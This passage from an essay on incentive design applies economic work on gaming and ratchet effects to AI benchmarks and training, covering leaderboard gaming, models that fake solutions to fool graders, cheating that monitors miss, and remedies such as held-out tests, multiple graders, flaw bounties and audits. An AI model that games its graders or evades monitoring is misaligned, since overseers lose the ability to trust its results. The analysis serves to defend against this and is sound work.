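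A different weakness of outside control is that test makers can depend on the companies they test. Arena depends on AI companies for its revenue, and both Arena and ARC Prize need the companies' cooperation to test unreleased models. A test maker that is too strict may lose access to the models that make its ranking interesting. This gives companies influence over the rules without anyone behaving dishonestly, and that influence would be hard to distinguish from a test maker's ordinary willingness to listen. For example, OpenAI's complaint about the ARC-AGI-3 harness was reasonable, but it also favoured OpenAI.

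A payer can avoid much of this by writing its own test. For example, a shop can try three AI systems on last month's real enquiries without showing the enquiries to the vendors beforehand. Nobody has had time to game this test, and it measures something close to what the shop wants. The test will be small and may contain errors of its own. Vendors also have to trust the shop not to tighten the standard once the work is done, and those paid by outcome have reason to want that promise in writing, as pieceworkers do.

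## Remedies and how well they transfer to AI

The most direct remedy for withholding is a promise to keep the terms fixed for a stated time. Lincoln Electric built its piece rates on such a promise, and the tree planters on the longer block produced far more under one. But the software salespeople Larkin studied gamed terms they knew were fixed. The narrower promise discussed earlier, which leaves the principal free to close off tricks, is safer if agents can tell closing off a trick from raising a target.

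A principal that can't make a believable promise can try to arrange things so that an agent's good results don't raise its own target.

### Targets from other people's results

In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) proposed that a regulator should pay each firm according to the costs of other, identical firms. Suppose three hospitals each spend $10,000 on the same operation, and the payer gives each one the average cost of the other two. Hospital A then cuts its cost to $9,000. Its payment stays at $10,000, so it keeps the $1,000 difference. The other two now receive only $9,500 and lose $500 on each operation until they catch up. Once they do, all three payments drop to $9,000 and the payer gets the saving. If the payer had based A's payment on A's own costs, A would have lost its gain at the next revision.

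In Shleifer's model, every firm cuts its costs by the efficient amount. The method can also allow for differences between firms if the regulator can observe them. Shleifer says his scheme is very similar to Medicare's hospital payments, which depend on the patient's diagnosis group. If a hospital's patients are sicker than their records show, it loses money however well it works. A hospital with unusually healthy patients profits without saving anything, as also happened under the regional adjustment for ACOs.

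Peer-based targets don't stop participants from inflating their numbers. If all three hospitals pad their reported costs by $1,000, all three prices go up by $1,000. The job-training centres didn't need to collude, because when some improved their measured results by timing their files, the standard rose for everyone.

AI companies already compete on peer-based measures. An Arena score depends on how often voters prefer a model to its rivals, so a company that held back an improvement would lose rank without getting an easier target in return. This may be why nearly all documented gaming of leaderboards inflates scores.

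Rotation can also weaken the ratchet effect. In 1987 the economists Barry Ickes and Larry Samuelson showed that moving people between jobs can do this because someone about to leave a job won't have to work under the target that her results produce. In the earlier example from Roy's shop, an operator gained $2 by going over the ceiling for one shift, but faced a one-in-ten chance of losing $3.20 on every later shift. With six shifts left on the job, his expected loss would be $1.92, slightly less than his gain. The next operator would inherit the lower price, though, and would have good reason to object. Rotation also wastes some of what people learn by staying in one job, and it doesn't help when a worker is hiding her own speed, because that goes with her to the next job.

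### Letting the agent choose the target

From 1971, Soviet planners tried to get managers to reveal how much their factories could produce by offering them a choice of targets. Weitzman analysed the scheme in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976). In a simplified version, the manager announces a target and earns 0.6 for each unit announced. She earns another 0.4 for each unit she makes above the target and loses 0.9 for each unit below it. The table shows what she earns if her factory can make 100 units.

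| Announced target | Paid for the announcement | Adjustment for actual output | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 48 | +8 | 56 |
| 100 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 120 | 72 | −18 | 54 |

If she leaves out a unit that she can make, she earns 0.4 for it instead of 0.6. If she promises a unit that she can't make, she gains 0.6 and loses 0.9. An honest announcement therefore earns her the most at any capacity, as long as the rate for announced units lies between the rate for extra units and the penalty for missing ones. Soviet rules required the rate for extra units to be at least 30% lower than the rate for announced units, and the penalty to be at least 30% higher.

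Weitzman shows that a manager who isn't sure of her capacity will announce a figure that she has a (0.9 − 0.6)/(0.9 − 0.4), or 60%, chance of reaching. If the planners raise the penalty from 0.9 to 1.1, the chance becomes 71%. They may want managers to be this cautious about parts that other factories need, since a shortage stops production elsewhere and a surplus is nearly worthless. This need for coordination was Weitzman's reason for having targets instead of simply paying for output.

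Managers again have a reason to understate if the planners use this year's announcement to set next year's menu. Suppose that next year the planners pay the 0.6 only on units above a base, and set the base at half of this year's announcement. A manager who announces 80 instead of 100 loses 4 this year, but next year her base is 40 instead of 50, which gains her 6. If she values next year's money as much as this year's, understating pays whenever the planners set the base at more than a third of the announcement.

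The planners could instead set the base from her output, but then she would do best to announce a low figure and produce exactly that. If half of her output carries over, each unit earns her 0.6 now and loses her 0.3 next year, so she will make only the units whose effort costs her less than the remaining 0.3. Her announcements will be accurate, but the planners still won't learn her capacity.

The planners responded by fixing each year's terms at the start of a five-year plan. Weitzman thought this made the problem much less acute without removing it. The instructions also made vague exceptions for extraordinary situations, and the authorities had previously tinkered with bonus schemes to even out differences between enterprises. He called the scheme a clever innovation but wanted to see how it worked in practice. Snowberger (1977), in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, began to study what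 happens over two periods when planners adjust targets to past performance. Grigoriadis says in lecture slides that the scheme failed because planners raised the next target. The theory predicts this, but lecture slides are weak evidence of what Soviet planners did.

A shop that hires an AI customer-service system could offer its vendor a similar menu. The vendor would forecast how many of next month's enquiries the system will resolve, and the shop would use the forecast to decide how many staff it needs. The menu would encourage the vendor to forecast honestly, but the vendor could still misreport how many enquiries were resolved, so the shop would have to check what the vendor counts as a resolution.

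### Hiding how the measures count

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't know which parts the examiners would test. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when similar secrecy helps an employer. In their model, a worker has two tasks and only she knows which is easier for her. The employer wants a balance of both.

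Suppose a worker has ten hours, in which she could make 11 units of A or 10 units of B. If her employer pays $10 for every unit, she makes only A and earns $110. Now suppose the employer announces that it will toss a coin after the work is done to choose A or B, and will pay $20 a unit for that task and nothing for the other. If she makes only A, she earns either $220 or nothing, an average of $110. If she makes about 5.2 units of each, she earns $105 for certain. If she dislikes risk enough, she will give up the extra $5 in average earnings and divide her time almost evenly.

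If she could make 20 units of A, she would choose between a gamble worth $200 on average and a certain $133. Many people would then lean towards A and accept some risk, so the employer would have to pay them more to take the job. Ederer and colleagues prove that for any random scheme of this kind, some transparent scheme produces the same total effort with less risk. Random weights are therefore worth using only if a better balance of effort is worth more to the employer than the extra pay the risk requires.

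Opaque pay schemes are not worth using if the employer knows which task the worker prefers, because it can then pay more for the other one. They also fail if the worker isn't risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or if the employer has little need for balance between them. In the model, they beat every transparent scheme when balance matters enough and the worker only slightly prefers one task. They also do so when she is very risk-averse and the measures contain little random error, or when the errors in the two measures nearly always move together. In these cases, the employer does almost as well as if it knew her preference.

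All of this applies to pay that rises in a straight line with each measure. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a more elaborate transparent contract could do better still, but think it would be hard to describe and understand. Their real-world examples mostly show that people game published formulas, which doesn't prove that they would game secret ones less. For instance, American law schools created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures in a magazine's ranking.

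Secrecy also makes a principal's promise hard to check, because an agent who can't see the weights can't tell whether the principal has closed off a trick or made the whole scheme less generous. And the principal can't count on the kind of confusion that hid the warehouse's ratchet.

### Bonuses that depend on judgement

Managers at the food company Heinz once received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. They produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying for services in advance. A superior who noticed this could have withheld part of the bonus, even without a rule against it. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) analyses when workers can rely on a bonus that depends on a superior's judgement. A court can't enforce such a bonus because no outsider can verify the judgement, so the firm can save money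 by claiming that good work was poor.

A discretionary bonus is credible if the firm would lose more in future by refusing to pay it than it would save. Suppose a firm promises a bonus of $5,000, and the better work this brings is worth $1,000 a year more to the firm than the best it could get from formula pay alone. At a discount rate of 10%, that future gain is worth $10,000, so the firm pays. Suppose the firm then gets a more accurate measure for its formula, and the advantage of offering the bonus drops to $400 a year, worth $4,000. The firm would now rather keep the $5,000. Workers can foresee this, so they stop responding to the promised bonus.

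A better measure can therefore make an employer worse off. Budde (2006), in *Distorted performance measurement and relational contracts*, calculates when this happens in a similar model. When formula pay alone would achieve less than 80% of the value of a perfect contract, an employer with a discount rate of 10% can make up the difference with a discretionary bonus. Above about 91%, no promise of a discretionary bonus is credible, so an employer whose measure improves from 80% to 91% loses about 9% of the possible value.

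Budde's remedy is to have the bonus replace part of the formula pay instead of adding to it. If a $5,000 bonus replaces $4,500 of expected formula pay, a firm that withholds the bonus owes the formula pay instead, so it expects to save only $500 by breaking its word. A better measure can also support discretionary bonuses. If formula pay alone works too poorly to keep the firm and the worker together, a better measure makes their relationship more valuable, so the firm has more to lose by cheating.

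An employer can also commit itself to a total sum and use its judgement only to divide it, so that it saves nothing by rating everyone badly. But *Relational Contracts With and Between Agents* (Baldenius and Glover, 2010) shows that under such a bonus pool, employees who work together for a long time can agree to all take it easy, or to take turns working hard. Baldenius and Glover suggest that rotating employees might help, because it separates them from each other without shortening their time with the employer. If the employer instead promises each employee a bonus individually, a long relationship helps, because it gives the employer more reason to keep its promise. Zábojník (2010) argues that discretionary pay can work even if the relationship has a known end, partly because an evaluation also gives the worker useful feedback.

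### Several measures at car dealerships

Many employers combine formulas and judgement. Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues (2004) surveyed American car dealerships in 1999 for *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* and received answers from 326. Most managers' main bonus depended on some version of profit. About a quarter had a second formula bonus, and 20 to 25% received a discretionary one. The managers also rated how strongly each measure encouraged them to manipulate it.

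Dealerships didn't clearly reduce the main bonus when managers said its measure was easy to manipulate, but they seem to have dealt with the problem through other rewards. The second and third bonuses were larger when their measures were harder to manipulate than the main bonus's measure. The discretionary bonus was smaller when a manager had earned a large main bonus on an easily manipulated measure, as if the owner were taking some of it back. Missing the target on such a measure also did more harm to a manager's chances of a raise or promotion.

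The survey describes how dealerships design their pay, but doesn't measure whether managers then gamed it less. It relies on the opinions of people who might have been manipulating the measures themselves, and dealerships that combined measures may have differed in other ways. The extra bonuses also more often had minimum levels and lump sums, which created new thresholds that managers could plan around, as the training centres did with theirs.

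### Which remedies need an agent that looks ahead

Companies anticipate and care about later rewards, while ordinary training changes a model only in response to scores it has already received. How far most of the remedies transfer depends on this difference.

| Remedy | What it needs from the agent | AI companies | Models in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms, peer-based targets, rotation | Concern about later terms | Useful against withholding | Little to correct, because training ignores later terms |
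| Menu of targets | A response to one combined payment | Useful if the next menu doesn't depend on the last choice | Possible, if one score covers both the forecast and the result |
| Random weights | Dislike of risk | Plausible for a company that depends on a few launches | No balancing effect, because training follows the average score |
| Discretionary bonus | Trust in a promise | Useful in long relationships | No promise needed, since a reviewer's rating is one more score |
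| Several measures | A response to each measure | Useful | Useful if each grader catches something the others miss |

The first row could still matter for the exceptions described earlier, such as AI agents that keep their memory between tasks.

Random weights fail for an ordinary model because training favours the option with the higher average payment. In the coin-toss example, the gamble averages $110 and the even split only $105. A developer can instead use a scoring rule too complicated for a worker to follow, because training doesn't require the model to understand the rule. For example, the developer could score each attempt by the worse of the two possible payments. Making only A would then score zero, and the even split would score higher.

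Liu and colleagues built a training method on this principle. The candidate rewards are all those that would correlate with the developer's score to a chosen degree when a reference system does the work. The method trains the new system on whichever of these rewards gives it the worst result. In five simulated environments, this produced better worst-case results than an existing method that penalises a system for moving away from the reference. That comparison favours a method that trains for the worst case, but Liu and colleagues also report higher average rewards across a wide range of correlations. In one version, the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the developer can see which weights would do the most damage.

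Varying the graders raises a similar choice between picking one at random for each attempt and requiring every attempt to satisfy them all. In the earlier example of a hard coding task, honest work succeeds 5% of the time. If a fake fools one of ten graders and the developer picks a grader at random, the fake passes 10% of the time, so training still favours it. If an attempt has to satisfy all ten, the fake never passes, but more correct solutions fail too. If each grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct solutions, independently of the others, about 40% of correct solutions are rejected by at least one. Honest success then drops from 5% to 3%. Training now favours honest work over the fake, but the developer pays for ten graders and has fewer successful attempts to train on.

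### Tests that nobody can train on

A developer can keep one measure out of training and use it only to check the result. This works even with a model that doesn't look ahead, because training can't teach a model to fool a measure that has no effect on its score. It therefore avoids the problem in the puzzle experiment by Ward and colleagues, where penalties redirected the cheating.

A developer can easily lose the separation between monitoring models and choosing among them. Suppose 100 training runs produce 20 honest models, 70 whose cheating the monitor catches, and 10 whose cheating it misses. A developer that discards every run with a warning keeps 30, and a third of those cheat. If it then picks the run with the highest training score, it will probably pick a cheating model, because cheating raises that score. The monitor has still helped, but a clean result is now weaker evidence that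 the chosen model is honest. A second monitor that plays no part in the choice would give better evidence.

Developers could also borrow Courty and Marschke's test from the job-training programme. If the training score keeps rising but increasingly disagrees with a measure kept out of training, the model may be gaming the score. The disagreement may also grow because the model has reached harder tasks on which the two measures differ anyway, so developers should read some of the attempts before drawing a conclusion.

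For companies, the nearest equivalent is a private set of test questions. Unlike random weights, it works even if companies don't mind risk, because they can't prepare a model for particular questions they have never seen. But testing a model on its developer's servers sends the questions to the developer, so even a private set needs new questions from time to time. A company could also enter many variants and publish the best score, so a private test would still need the limits that Singh and colleagues proposed for Arena.

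Keeping test questions private also makes errors in them harder to find. OpenAI's engineers found the flaws in SWE-bench Verified by reading the problems and their tests. If outsiders can't do this, the test maker should at least let independent reviewers check the answers, and release questions when it retires them.

### Paying for flaws and checking claims

A test maker can pay people who report flaws in a measure. The soccer-ball experiment, a distant precedent, paid workers to reveal something their normal pay gave them a reason to hide. The reward has to exceed what the informant could earn by keeping quiet. A company that expects a trick to bring in $1 million of sales won't report it for $10,000, but a student or a rival might. The test maker should pay only for flaws it can confirm, and should not pay the people who wrote the test, because they could plant flaws to collect the reward.

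Rewarding a model for reporting flaws during training is riskier. In the coding example, honest work scored 0.05 on average and faking 0.10. If a confirmed report of a flaw scored 0.20, training would favour reporting over faking, but also over honest work. A developer can avoid this by having a separate model search for flaws, as in the hacker-fixer loops described earlier, and training the working model on the repaired grader.

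An outside audit can deter companies because they can foresee being caught. If a company would gain $1 million by entering a customised model, and the auditor checks one entry in ten, the company must stand to lose more than $10 million for the audit to deter it. When a check takes little effort, such as comparing the released model with the tested one, it makes more sense to check every entry. The prospect of an audit doesn't deter a model in training, but its developer can use the findings to correct the grader and restart training from an earlier copy.

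The auditor must also be free to report bad news. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post, and readers have to take METR's word that this made no difference to the conclusions. A better contract would let the company correct facts and remove trade secrets without giving it a veto, and would set the auditor's fee before anyone knows the result.

Companies benefit from advance notice of changes as well. OpenAI endorsed SWE-bench Pro for only five months, which is little time for a developer that plans its training around a test. A test maker could promise to keep the scoring rules for a year, except to correct proven errors, and could announce the date of a new version without revealing the questions. It could also publish scores on both the old and new versions for a while, much as ARC Prize now does with its two harnesses, so that readers could distinguish an improvement in the models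 from a change in the test.

Announcing a rule in advance can backfire if the rule bases a company's next target on results the company can still change, as with the base year of Medicare's LEAD model. A client that plans to base an AI vendor's next target on the vendor's past resolution rate can avoid this by using only months that ended before it announced the rule. This works only once, because the vendor will expect the same rule at the next renewal.
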